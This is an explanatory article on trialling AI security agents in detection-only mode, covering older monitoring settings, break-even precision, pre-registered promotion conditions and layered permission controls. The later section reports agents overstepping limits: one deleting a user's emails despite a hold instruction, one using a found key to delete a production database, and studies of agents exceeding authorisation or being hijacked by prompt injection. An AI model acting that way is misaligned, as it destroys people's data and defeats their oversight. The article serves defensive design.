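# Running autonomous security agents in detection-only mode before granting them remediation actions

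## What detection-only operation is and where it comes from

In detection-only mode, an AI security agent reports what it finds and what it would do about it, but cannot act. Suppose an agent monitoring a company's file server detects at 10:14 a.m. that the server has renamed four thousand files in three minutes. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can sell back the key, produces that pattern, but so does a records department switching its archive to a new naming scheme. The agent could report the renaming to a person or cut the server off from the network. Waiting for a person gives ransomware time to encrypt more files, but cutting off the server while the records department is using it leaves an office without its documents and an archive half renamed. In detection-only mode, the agent reports the renaming and notes that it would have isolated the server at 10:14. The server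 stays connected unless a person disconnects it.

A security agent is software built on an AI model that investigates security data with tools and can choose its own next steps. A remediation action is a change made to stop or fix a security problem, such as isolating the server, disabling an account or changing a configuration. The note about 10:14 is a proposed action, the exact remediation action the agent would have taken, recorded with its target and time but not executed. Detection-only mode is also called advisory, report-only or shadow mode.

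### Steps, modes and agent classes

In larger organisations, a case like the file server goes to a security operations centre, a team that monitors the organisation's systems, often around the clock. Tools on laptops, servers, mail gateways and cloud accounts send the team alerts. Analysts sort the alerts by urgency (triage), investigate those that seem serious, decide what to do, and then make the change or ask whoever runs the system to make it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025), a review of 274 papers, divides defensive work into detection, triage, remediation and response, with threat hunting, forensics and root-cause analysis as separate stages.

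A coarser division into detecting, investigating, recommending and acting is more useful for deciding what an agent may do. With the file server, detecting means noticing the burst of renaming. Investigating means finding out which account and which program did it, and whether anyone had scheduled a migration. Recommending means naming the change to make, and acting means making it. An agent can do the first three with read permission alone, but acting requires permission to change things, which detection-only mode withholds.

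Agents can also run in two other modes. In one, the agent prepares an action, such as isolating a server, and carries it out once a person approves. In the other, it acts without approval and the person learns of it afterwards. A human decides in both approval mode and detection-only mode, but in approval mode the agent can act as soon as an analyst clicks "yes", and a tired analyst who does so forty times a night is a weak safeguard. In detection-only mode, an analyst who believes the agent's report has to isolate the server by hand, under their own account.

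Shahriar and colleagues use a finer scale. At level 0 a system only recommends, at level 1 it assists a human operator, at level 2 it executes parts of a workflow but needs approval at critical points, and at level 3 it runs the whole workflow with little or no human involvement. Detection-only mode is their level 0. In their scale, the levels measure the authority a system is designed to have, not the ability of its model, so the same model can power a level 1 assistant and a level 3 agent. A trial is possible because an organisation can keep the same agent and change only what it may do, and can do so for one kind of action at a time. A promotion gives an agent the power to carry out a kind of action it could previously only propose.

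Agents also differ by role. Red agents look for weaknesses, blue agents detect and investigate, and green agents remediate. The first two colours come from human security teams, where a red team probes a system for exploitable flaws and a blue team watches over systems in operation. Green was added later, and vendors now sell all three, including Microsoft in its Perception product and the cloud-security company Wiz. Agents with the same role form an agent class, but their class doesn't determine what they are permitted to do. Microsoft describes green agents as remediating in one place and as recommending actions in another. Both descriptions can be true, because a green agent in detection-only mode writes out the fix it would have made and leaves the system unchanged. A blue agent with enough permissions, meanwhile, could isolate a server. Shahriar and colleagues found that offensive agents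 in the research literature are more autonomous than defensive ones, which often have to wait for human approval.

### Four outcomes and four measures

Whatever its class, an agent that flags some cases and passes over others can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The agent flags the case | The agent does not flag the case |
|---|---|---|
| **The problem is real** | True positive: it reports the ransomware | False negative, or missed attack: it takes the ransomware for a migration |
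| **The case is harmless** | False positive: it reports the records department | True negative: it recognises the migration and moves on |

To fill in the table, someone has to determine, independently of the agent, which row each case belongs in. This work is called adjudication, and without it a trial produces only the agent's unverified judgments.

Suppose a company's triage agent judges 10,000 alerts in 30 days. The base rate is the share of those alerts that are real attacks. Recall is the share of the real attacks that the agent flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that it wrongly flags, and precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks. People often confuse the last two because false positives worsen both, but they have different denominators. When real attacks are rare, an agent can have a low false-positive rate and still fill the analysts'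 queue mostly with false alarms.

In *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Scarfone and Mell (2007) wrote that all such systems produce false positives and false negatives. They observed that many organisations deliberately accept more false positives in order to miss fewer attacks, even though analysts must spend more time reviewing alerts. This tradeoff makes sense when a false positive takes ten minutes to read, but much less sense when it cuts an office off from its file server. A sensitivity that suits an agent that only reports may therefore be quite wrong for the same agent once it can take remediation actions.

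### Older systems with a monitoring setting

Security teams had to choose between detection and prevention long before there were AI agents. Scarfone and Mell define intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents. Intrusion prevention adds an attempt to stop the incident. A prevention system might end the attack itself, change its surroundings (by reconfiguring a firewall, for example) or alter the attack's content. The two also differ in where they sit on a network, because a detector needs only a copy of the traffic, while a system that blocks traffic usually has to be in its path.

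Some of these products had what Scarfone and Mell call a learning or simulation mode, in which the sensor suppresses every prevention action and indicates when it would have performed one. Administrators can then adjust the settings before prevention disrupts harmless traffic. Scarfone and Mell advised organisations to begin on live networks with only a few sensors and with prevention disabled, because a new, untuned installation tends to produce so many false positives that they could overwhelm the people tuning it. Administrators could also usually switch prevention on or off for each type of alert, which is a form of promotion by kind of action. The guide is old, though its advice to start with prevention off has aged better than its product descriptions. NIST has never replaced it. A revision was drafted in 2012, but NIST retired the draft because the comments it had gathered no longer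 fitted current technology or threats.

A web application firewall applies the same idea to a single website. It checks each request against a list of rules and can refuse those that look like attacks. The recommended configuration file of ModSecurity, a widely used firewall of this type, sets the rule engine to "DetectionOnly". According to a comment in the file, starting this way minimises the chance of disruption after installation. Debian Linux already used this setting by default when *Starting with modsecurity* (Gonzalez Iniesta, 2012) explained to users that the firewall would log matching rules without acting on requests.

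Even here, the log doesn't perfectly predict what blocking will do. ModSecurity's file sets a size limit of about 13 megabytes on requests. In blocking mode, the firewall rejects anything larger, but in detection-only mode it examines the part that fits. A site whose customers upload large files could therefore see no problems during the trial and start refusing uploads on the first day of blocking. The firewall from Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a monitoring setting, Count, that records each match and takes no action on the request. AWS warns that Count generally produces more matches than live operation will, because a rule that blocks a request ends the inspection, while a rule that only counts it passes the request to later rules, which may also match it. AWS still recommends running Count mode on production traffic, after a round in a test environment, before enabling the rules.

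On Windows computers, Microsoft's attack surface reduction rules block behaviour common in malicious software, such as an Office document launching another program. Ordinary business software, much of it written with little thought for security, does some of the same things. Microsoft's *Recommendations for deploying the latest attack surface reduction rules for maximum impact* (2019) listed three settings, off, audit and block, and advised starting every rule in audit, which only monitors. Microsoft's current guidance includes a further setting, Warn, which blocks the behaviour but lets the user override the block for 24 hours. It also says that a small group of "standard protection" rules can mostly go straight to Block because they rarely disturb anyone, while the others need a period in Audit first. For a rule with almost no side effects, a monitoring period delays protection and reveals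 little.

For the remaining rules, Microsoft describes a rollout in rings, each a wider group of computers than the last. In each ring, administrators switch the rules to Audit, review the detections, add exclusions for software the business needs, switch to Block, review again, and return any rule that causes problems to Audit. Microsoft notes that an excluded file runs freely and that the rules record no events about it, so each exclusion added to remove a false positive can also keep the rule from detecting a real attack.

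The most formal precedent is DMARC, an email standard for dealing with messages that have a false address in the "From" line, where anyone can type one. The owner of an internet domain publishes a record in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of names, stating how receiving mail systems should treat messages that carry the domain in their "From" line but fail authentication. To pass, a message must either come from a server the owner has listed or carry a valid cryptographic signature, and the domain behind that check must match the one in the "From" line. For messages that fail, the owner can ask receivers to refuse them ("p=reject"), ask receivers to treat them as suspicious ("p=quarantine"), or state no preference ("p=none"). At "p=none" the owner can still ask for reports, which receivers compile from all the mail they have seen under that domain.

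Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current text of the standard, call this combination of "p=none" and incoming reports Monitoring Mode. They forbid receivers to handle mail differently because of a "p=none" policy. They say owners start there because, in all but trivial cases, somebody has forgotten a server or doesn't know about a contract with an outside sender. The reports reveal such mail, and the owner must fix the authentication of legitimate mail before moving to a stricter policy. That can take many months, and DMARC never requires an owner to leave "p=none". Herr and Levine advise against "p=reject" for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. An owner who wants it anyway should first spend at least a month at "p=none" and then an equally long period at "p=quarantine".

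The reports are incomplete because receivers don't have to send them, and they omit any message that a receiver rejects early, on the server check alone. Monitoring at "p=none" shows the owner that some relayed mail failed the check, but it doesn't cause the lost subscriptions that rejection can. When a receiver rejects messages that a mailing list has relayed, the list's software may conclude that the subscriber's address no longer works and cancel the subscription.

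The email-security vendor Skysnag dates the previous version of the DMARC specification to 2015. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that the new version came out on 20 May 2026, so this monitoring stage has stayed in use for more than a decade and through a full revision.

### Why an agent's record is weaker evidence than a rule's log

All these settings depend on the log coming from the same mechanism that will later do the blocking. Microsoft describes a rule in Audit mode as enabled "as if in Block mode, but without taking action". Such a rule gives the same result each time it evaluates the same program launch. Where the log differs from live behaviour, as with the two firewalls, the cause is known and an administrator can allow for it.

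An agent offers no such guarantee. Its language model usually picks each piece of output by a weighted random draw, so two runs on the same alert can end differently. One run might check the calendar of planned changes, find the records department's migration and close the case. Another might start with the list of running programs, find an unfamiliar script and propose isolating the server. The order of these steps isn't set in advance. Shahriar and colleagues describe an agent's work as a loop in which it selects an action, executes it, observes the result and adjusts, perhaps many times within a single plan. Detection-only mode stops this loop before a remediation action executes, so the agent can't observe the effect of isolating the server. Analysts therefore can't see what it would have done next, a gap that doesn't exist for a blocking rule because the rule has no next step.

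The model can also change during the trial. Microsoft says that Perception selects among several general and specialised models to balance quality, speed and cost, so different models may assess similar alerts in the first and fourth weeks. Rules change too. For example, Microsoft continually updates the threat information and detection logic behind its attack surface reduction rules. Switching models is probably a much larger change of the same kind, since it can alter how the agent handles every type of case at once.

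An agent also has a wider range of possible actions than a rule or a policy. A rule that blocks Office from launching programs does only that, and a DMARC policy has two enforcement values. An agent with an administrator's tools can isolate the server, disable the account that renamed the files, kill the program, restore a backup that overwrites the morning's work, or do several of these in an order nobody has tried.

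When a rule's log shows that it would have blocked the accounting department's spreadsheet a hundred times last month, the administrator can expect about a hundred blocks next month if nothing else changes. A hundred isolations proposed by an agent show only what it proposed on those occasions, with the models then in use, up to the first change it would have made. Unlike a rule's log, however, the agent's record includes the queries it ran and the evidence it cited, which a reviewer can check against the systems themselves.

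## Setting the conditions for promotion before the trial starts

Suppose reviewers conclude after a detection-only trial that 60% of the isolations an agent proposed were aimed at real attacks. One manager might argue for promoting the agent because the old alerting tool did much worse, while another might object that four in ten isolations would have cut off somebody doing their job. Both points are true, and if nobody wrote down beforehand what percentage would be enough, the decision goes to whoever argues better. The people running the trial usually built or bought the agent, so they have a stake in seeing it promoted.

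*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes how Wu built a monitoring tool and then had to decide how far to trust it. The same operation had already made mistakes in both directions. One mechanism accepted as verified turned out to check nothing, and some useful defences were left in shadow mode permanently out of caution. As a remedy, Wu borrowed pre-registration from experimental science, where researchers commit to their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data. For a security agent, that means writing down the conditions for promotion and the rules for counting results before anyone reads the first proposed action.

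Conditions for promotion need more than good questions. *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026), a United Nations University blog post, advised buyers of Microsoft's agent product to set clear validation criteria while it was in preview. The post listed seven things to check, including whether the agents find meaningful risks, whether investigations get shorter and whether rollback works. These checks are sensible, but none includes a number, and buyers who have just paid for an agent will rarely judge its findings to be meaningless.

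### The break-even precision

An organisation can set a numerical condition for promotion by comparing the loss from a wrong action with the loss from a late one. Let p be the chance that a finding is real. Let C be the loss from acting on a harmless target, such as the working time lost when the agent isolates a healthy laptop. Let B be the loss avoided when the agent acts at once instead of after human review. B is usually much smaller than the total damage an attack could do. If an analyst would have isolated the same laptop twenty minutes later, B is only the damage the attack would have done in those twenty minutes.

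Acting at once saves B with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p. It pays on average when

pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and so

p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. Precision is the measured counterpart of p. The false-positive rate can't replace precision here because the formula applies to a case the agent has already flagged.

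Suppose B is $5,000 for any computer. If wrongly isolating an office laptop costs $200, the break-even precision is 200 / 5,200, or 3.8%. If wrongly isolating a production server, which customers or other systems depend on, costs $20,000, the break-even precision is 20,000 / 25,000, or 80%. An agent with the same track record on both could therefore easily exceed the threshold for laptops but fall far short of the one for servers.

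The conditions for promotion have to be specific to each kind of action and each kind of target, because a single pass mark for the whole agent would block some actions that save money and allow others that lose it. Suppose the company sets the pass mark at 50%. An agent that is right about 40% of the laptops it flags for isolation would fail, although 100 isolations would save $200,000 on the 40 real attacks and waste only $12,000 on the other 60. An agent that is right about 50% of the servers it flags would pass, although 100 isolations would save $250,000 and waste $1 million. Some targets may also need their own conditions at certain times, such as the finance director's laptop on the last day of the quarter.

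An average can also hide a type of finding that the agent often gets wrong. An agent's server isolations might be right 85% of the time overall because its ransomware findings are nearly always right, while its findings about odd login times are right half the time. The agent should then be promoted only for ransomware findings.

The laptop mark looks very low. At 3.8%, one isolation in 26 stops a real attack and the other 25 interrupt innocent employees. This breaks even because 25 interruptions at $200 each cost $5,000, the same amount that stopping one attack saves. A company that finds this ratio intolerable has probably set C too low, by counting the lost hour but not the employees who learn to work around the security team. At C = $1,000, the mark rises to 17%.

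### Where the formula fails

C is an average, and rare disasters can dominate an average without appearing in a trial. Suppose that wrongly isolating a server usually costs $2,000, but that one time in a thousand the server turns out to run payments for every shop in a chain, and the mistake costs $20 million. Someone who has seen only ordinary mistakes would put C at $2,000 and the break-even precision at 29%. The true average is about $22,000, which raises the break-even precision to 81%. A hundred wrong isolations would have roughly a 90% chance of including no disaster. If $20 million would bankrupt the company, the average is the wrong guide, and the company would do better to list such servers by name and keep the agent away from them whatever its precision.

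B is even harder to estimate, because most attacks do little extra harm in an hour but a few do an enormous amount. An opinion piece, TechRadar's *The ascent of autonomous attacks and the race to contain them*, puts the total loss from a 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at £485 million. B would be whatever part of that loss faster action could have prevented. With C fixed at $20,000, the break-even precision for a server is 98% if B is $500 and 3.8% if B is $500,000. Anyone who can choose B after seeing the results can therefore decide whether the agent passes. To prevent this, the estimates of B and C, and the pass marks that follow from them, need to be written down before the trial.

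### Wu's pre-registered deployment

Wu found no earlier report of a monitoring component put into live use under such a protocol, but describes the practice only as uncommon and does not claim to be first. Wu's "observer", which was not a security agent, checked the output of one operator's AI system for internal errors that the system had turned into fluent, believable text. In an earlier incident, the system had received an error page and presented it to its user as an analysis of a "platform crisis".

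The observer applied five fixed text rules, each drawn from a past incident. When a rule fired, a language model reviewed the text and had to quote its evidence word for word. In shadow mode, the verdicts appeared in a separate section of a daily report. In what Wu calls enforcing mode, they lowered the system's quality scores and paged a human. The observer repaired nothing in either mode, so a wrong verdict interrupted someone, which is much less disruptive than wrongly isolating a server.

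Wu registered three conditions for leaving shadow mode before reading the shadow data:

- No recurring false positive remained unfixed.
- The observer had made at least one confirmed catch, or else had gone through a clean window, a period in which it fired at nothing.
- A day without findings cost almost no language-model calls.

Returning to shadow mode took a change to one setting, which is Wu's reason for leaning towards promotion.

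The trial period exposed a false positive on the first production run, on 29 June 2026, when the rule that looks for repeated filler text fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. In enforcing mode, the same mistake would have recurred every day. Wu corrected the rule on 29 June, so the registered window, which ran from the next morning to 25 July, covered only the corrected observer. The observer produced no verdicts in those 26 days.

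Wu checked the conditions on 24 July and found that the observer met all three. A disconnected observer would have met them too, because it would have raised no false alarms, produced a clean window and cost nothing. Wu did have other evidence that this one worked. In offline tests, the rules caught all six known failures and flagged none of four harmless texts, and when Wu disabled the rule behind each catch, that failure went undetected. But the rules also missed all four failures that Wu had set aside as examples of patterns no rule covered. Promotion after a silent trial seems defensible for a tool that pages a human and can be reversed with one setting. It doesn't seem defensible for an agent that isolates servers, because the break-even formula requires a value for p and a silent trial doesn't provide one.

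The enforcing window should have covered 14 days from 26 July. Wu's rules excluded the first day because the field recording the mode was added partway through it, and the last day's record is missing because the host computer was off. The observer issued no verdicts on the 12 observed days, so precision was zero divided by zero, and Wu reported it as undefined. Wu had committed in advance to treating a quiet window as absence of evidence, which ruled out reporting 100% precision on the grounds that there were no false positives. By 5 October another 56 enforcing-mode records had accumulated, again without a verdict. Wu can't tell whether there were no failures to catch or the observer was unable to catch them, and notes that repairs made after the earlier incidents may have made such failures rarer.

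The paper is inconsistent about when the analysis rules were frozen. The abstract says this happened before the enforcing window opened, but the main text gives the date as 31 July, five days after enforcing mode began, and says only that nobody had read the data yet. Wu also built the observer with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which drafted the paper, and there was no independent judge. A security team can easily do better by giving a dated copy of its conditions to someone outside the project before the first alert.

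Wu's most transferable findings concern the switch between modes. Before promotion, Wu found that the mode setting never reached the observer, because the program that launched the observer didn't load the file containing the setting. Changing it to "on" would have had no effect. The observer had been in shadow mode only because that was the default. While pulling the data for the decision, Wu also discovered that the observer's own test suite had been adding about three invented failures a day to its production history for roughly two months.

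After Wu repaired both faults and switched the observer to enforcing mode, the scores at first stayed the same as in shadow mode, because the program added the observer's verdicts to the list of anomalies after assembling the scoring instructions. Reports were still labeled as if the verdicts affected the scores. An audit revealed the fault on the first day of enforcing mode. The same fault in a security agent would leave a company believing that the agent was containing attacks when it was still only reporting them.

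### The cost of waiting

The formula also estimates the cost of delaying an agent's promotion. If the agent that is right about 40% of laptops proposes 100 isolations a month, each extra month of waiting costs the company $188,000, which is the $200,000 the agent would have saved minus the $12,000 it would have wasted.

The standard warning is the late 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, in which thieves took 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. Target's FireEye detection system reportedly raised urgent alerts each time the attackers installed software to move the stolen data out, according to the Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The security team neither reacted nor let FireEye delete the software automatically. The earliest alerts came before any card data had left the network,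 according to a Bloomberg Businessweek passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Target Knew About Its Massive Hack*.

The evidence for the detail about automatic deletion is thin. Bloomberg Businessweek attributed it to two people who had audited FireEye's performance after the breach. The Senate staff's account, compiled from press coverage and expert analyses, cites the same article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

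If the report is right, Target's choice to switch off automatic deletion was common. In NDTV's *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach*, two outside experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the product was known for mistaking harmless data for malware and could halt a company's email and web traffic. They also thought Target probably received hundreds of similar alerts a day, and this one had only the generic label "malware.binary". A Target spokeswoman said the team had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". In MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014), the security chief of Bombardier Aerospace, another FireEye customer, defended keeping the last decision with people but warned that this puts pressure on them to find and neutralise infected computers quickly.

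The serious harm that false positives could cause was a good reason to keep automatic deletion off at first, but a weaker reason to keep it off everywhere indefinitely. Target had finished a months-long test of FireEye in May, half a year before the alerts. The end of that test would have been a natural time to ask which servers could tolerate automatic deletion. Retellings overstate how certain it is that deletion would have stopped the thieves. The thieves may have installed as many as five versions of their software, so they might well have tried again, and the Senate staff write only that deletion could potentially have blocked the software's effect.

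Attacks may also be getting faster, which would raise B. *What's new with Microsoft Perception at Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026), a product announcement from November, compares two phishing campaigns. One, from a year earlier, used a rented kit called EvilTokens and took about 14 days. More recent "comparable activity" took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. Analysts who need two hours to review a proposed action could respond near the start of a 14-day campaign, but an 85-minute campaign would be over before they finished the review. Two campaigns chosen by a company that sells a defense against them don't establish a trend, and the 3,000 figure counts users targeted, not accounts compromised. Still, a team whose reviews take two hours should know how many of its past attacks ended in less time.

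Several 2026 arguments for autonomous defence also rest on speed. Aubley (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI Defense* that it is time to take AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and remediate threats at machine speed. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (2026) claims that AI has brought the discovery and exploitation of software flaws to machine speed, and proposes using governed agents for defence. Ferguson (2026), in *Assume Autonomy*, shares the concern about speed but wants security leaders to rethink authority, oversight and recovery before automated decisions outpace human control.

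Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, denies that the speed is new. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), Hutchins recalls that in 2003 the Slammer worm doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one in under ten minutes. Hutchins also calls generative AI one of the slowest forms of automation, and argues that the defences which stop even the fastest attacks don't require it. The arithmetic supports this for worms, since Slammer could double 14 times while an agent investigated for two minutes. The agent would be about as late to help as an analyst, and only measures already in place would work. The argument from speed therefore favours promotion for attacks that are too fast for analysts but slow enough for the agent. Microsoft's 85-minute campaign would fit that description, but Slammer would be too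 fast for the agent and the 14-day campaign would be slow enough for analysts.

### Trials that never end

A trial without an end date continues by default, and DMARC, the email standard with a monitoring policy, shows how often this can happen. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found 458,467 domains with a DMARC record among the million most popular in July 2026. Only 46.9% of them had a policy of quarantining or rejecting all failing mail, and that share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in 30 days. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, sets the monitoring policy and gives no address for reports. Berezin thinks the owners copied it to satisfy a checklist and never returned to it. Google and Yahoo began requiring a DMARC record from bulk senders in 2024, and many owners did only what was required.

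Other samples look better. *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (Chenard, 2026) found that 64% of the domains with a policy enforced it, although 20.7% had no address for the summary reports. Chenard runs an email-security company and studied only the top 100,000 web domains. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) describes an earlier and much broader scan, in which the share of DMARC domains on the monitoring policy fell from 67.7% to 55.5% in a year. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 enforce their policies, while over half of the fast-growing firms on the Inc. 5000 list that have a record still only monitor. None of these counts measures how long a given domain has been monitoring, and some owners have good reason not to enforce, such as the trouble that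 strict policies cause for mailing lists.

A domain that monitors without collecting reports isn't on trial, and neither is a security agent if nobody judges the proposed actions in its log. If a company requires every agent to start in detection-only mode but sets no date for a decision, it could easily end up with logs that nobody judges, just as the bulk-sender rule produced empty records.

### A one-page trial plan

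The plan below is for the invented company whose triage agent judges 10,000 alerts in 30 days. It uses the invented costs from the break-even calculation and takes several rules from Wu. Unlike Wu's conditions, it doesn't allow promotion after a clean window, because a wrong isolation costs far more than a needless page.

| Item | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| **Dates** | The trial runs from 1 to 30 March 2027 in detection-only mode. The decision meeting takes place on 13 April. |
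| **Actions on trial** | Isolating an office laptop and isolating a production server. People keep all other actions. |
| **Assumed costs** | B is $5,000. C is $200 for a laptop and $20,000 for a server. Nobody revises these figures before the decision. |
| **Condition for laptops** | Precision above 3.8%, after allowing for sampling error. |
| **Condition for servers** | Precision above 80%, after allowing for sampling error. The payment servers stay off limits whatever the result. |
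| **Adjudication** | Two analysts who had no part in choosing the agent judge every proposed isolation. They see these cases mixed with alerts the agent passed over, without its verdicts. A third analyst settles disagreements, and cases that remain undecided count as harmless. |
| **Missed attacks** | Any real attack that a person finds and the agent didn't flag counts against the agent. The company also plants seeded attacks, harmless imitations that the agent ought to report. |
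| **Changes to the agent** | If anyone changes the model, its instructions or its tools, earlier results no longer count towards the conditions. |
| **If the agent falls short** | It stays in detection-only mode for that action. Another attempt needs a new plan and new cases. |
| **If nothing fires, or too little to judge** | The company records precision as undefined or unsettled and promotes nothing. It uses seeded attacks to check that the agent is receiving alerts, and extends the trial once, to 29 April. After that it removes the agent or keeps it as a reporting tool, and records why. |
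| **Before any promotion** | The team turns on the new power for one spare laptop, confirms that the agent can isolate it, and reconnects it. |
| **Who decides** | The head of IT operations, who did not buy the agent, signs this page before 1 March. The internal auditor keeps a dated copy. |

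## Removing the agent's power to act

The quickest way to put an agent in detection-only mode is to tell it to report and not act. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried this on 23 February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The instruction had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much bigger, and the software seems to have lost the instruction when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails, and Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

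If the agent's account had been limited to reading mail, the mail server would have refused every deletion, regardless of what happened to the instruction. The server's check doesn't depend on the model, whereas an instruction is one of many pieces of text the model processes. *ContextCov* (2026), a paper on coding agents, notes that agents can break a stated rule when it conflicts with other material or becomes less prominent in a long context.

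Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents overstep their authorisation when only instructions restrict them. They left unauthorised actions technically possible in 286 tasks and recorded 6,864 runs across four models. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs, and the rate was almost the same whether the models reasoned briefly or at length. The tasks were based on 44 real cases of overstepping, so a security agent doing routine work would probably overstep less often. But even the best combination of model and software overstepped in 10.5% of its runs.

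*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) more directly compares forbidding a tool in the prompt with removing it. Three models received 200 requests designed to tempt them into using tools outside their role. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, the models chose a forbidden tool in 4.0%, 11.5% and 37.0% of cases. When a filter removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list, the rate was necessarily zero. Uppala made the models pick a tool every time, which probably inflated the failure rates, and two of the three models were small. A better model might obey the ban more often, but the ban still couldn't guarantee, as the filter does, that the model never chooses a forbidden tool.

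Security agents also read text that attackers have written, such as emails, file names and log entries. Microsoft warns that instructions hidden in such content can hijack an agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Screening for hidden instructions wouldn't solve the whole problem, because Zhang and colleagues found that in matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under planted instructions (17.6%).

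### Five layers of control

An organisation can block an agent's power to act at five points between the model's output and the system the agent would change: the agent's identity, its role, its tools, the component that executes actions, and the network.

An agent's identity is the account it runs under. In Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI product for security teams, an administrator can create a dedicated identity for an agent or connect it to an existing user account. According to Microsoft, a connected agent inherits that user's access, so an agent connected to a security administrator's account can change whatever the administrator can. A dedicated identity prevents the agent from inheriting a user's access and makes its activity easy to find in the logs, but the agent can still do harm. Microsoft bars agent identities from the most powerful roles, such as Global Administrator, but allows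 them to be Exchange Administrators or Network Administrators.

An agent can also get permissions indirectly. According to Compass Security (2026), permissions may be assigned to the agent identity, to the blueprint from which Microsoft's system creates agent identities, or to the blueprint's own account. An administrator who checks only the agent identity can therefore miss an inherited permission. Datadog Security Labs adds that anyone who takes over a blueprint can control the identities associated with it.

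A read-only role makes the target system reject changes even when the agent requests them correctly. Some vendors already separate monitoring permissions from remediation permissions. Red Canary's *Permission Requirements for Microsoft* lists different permissions for its monitoring service and for the version that includes active remediation. AgileBlue, another security vendor, lists isolating a computer as a separate permission, which an organisation could withhold while granting others. Not every product offers this choice. The training module *Describe the Security Copilot agents in Microsoft Entra* covers agents with read and write permissions that administrators can't change or remove. Even where a read-only role is available, it doesn't limit what the agent reads.

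The tool list determines which operations the model can call. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets servers offer tools to AI models. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official server offers over 90 tools, and that nearly all programs using the protocol enable new tools as soon as a server adds them. So an update could give a reporting agent a tool for deleting code repositories. A list of permitted tools blocks such additions, which a list of forbidden tools would let through. The agent's calls also need a check when they are made, which Uppala included because a model can name a tool it was never shown.

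A general-purpose tool such as a command line can undo these restrictions, because it lets an agent do nearly anything its account permits. This is why the read-only tier in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) doesn't include one. The agent might also pass a task to another agent with wider permissions, which Uppala's filter doesn't prevent.

Agents often make changes by sending requests to an automation platform that holds the credentials for laptops, firewalls and accounts. During a trial, the organisation can take away the agent's right to send requests, or give the agent a separate copy of the platform with no live credentials. Either measure blocks changes the agent makes through the platform, but not changes it makes by connecting to a firewall directly.

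Network rules help when an agent finds credentials that nobody meant to give it. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, describes a coding agent that found a key in the code it was scanning, then used it to reach the production database and delete it. Limits on the agent's identity wouldn't have helped, because the key carried its own permissions. A rule that let the agent connect only to the systems it needed could have blocked the connection. But many services accept queries and changes at the same address, so a rule based on addresses can't let an agent list laptops while preventing it from isolating one.

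### Permissions in a real product

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent judges alerts in Defender, the company's security platform. Microsoft says the agent needs four read permissions and "Alerts (manage)" to handle suspicious emails. It doesn't need "Response (manage)", which Microsoft defines as the power to take response actions and approve pending ones, so its permissions look almost read-only.

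"Alerts (manage)" also allows its holder to start automated investigations, run scans and change device tags. When the agent judges an alert to be a false alarm, it uses this permission to mark the alert as a false positive and resolve it. Microsoft says that such a change "can easily be reversed", which is true of the alert's status, but analysts have little reason to reopen an alert that has left their queue. If the attack was real, the attacker has more time to act until someone reopens the alert.

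Closing or downgrading an alert is therefore an action. The invented company's trial plan leaves every action except isolation to people, so its triage agent may only propose a closure. Removing "Alerts (manage)" from Microsoft's agent would take away a permission the product requires. A company that keeps this permission should count each closure as an executed action and have analysts examine the closed alerts as if they were still open. Some of Microsoft's other agents come closer to pure reporting. For example, its Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent, which summarizes current threats, needs only roles with read access.

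### Testing that the agent is powerless

A settings page can't prove that an agent is powerless, since permissions may come from elsewhere and, as Wu's disconnected switch showed, a setting may not reach the software it is supposed to control. The refusal test checks directly. Somebody signs in with the agent's credentials, attempts each forbidden action on a test object, and confirms in the target system's log that nothing changed. For the invented company, the test could look like this:

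| Attempt with the agent's credentials | Test object | Expected result | Where to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an alert | A harmless test alert | Success | The alert's contents |
| Close the alert | The same alert | Refusal | The alert's history |
| Isolate a laptop | A spare laptop | Refusal | The list of completed and pending actions, and the laptop's connection |
| Disable an account | An account created for the test | Refusal | The directory's audit log |
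| Connect to a management address | A test server | No connection | The firewall's log |

The successful read shows that the credentials work, since expired credentials would also cause every forbidden action to be refused. An administrator should also first carry out each forbidden action under their own account and then undo it. Otherwise an error caused by a misspelt laptop name could be mistaken for a refusal.

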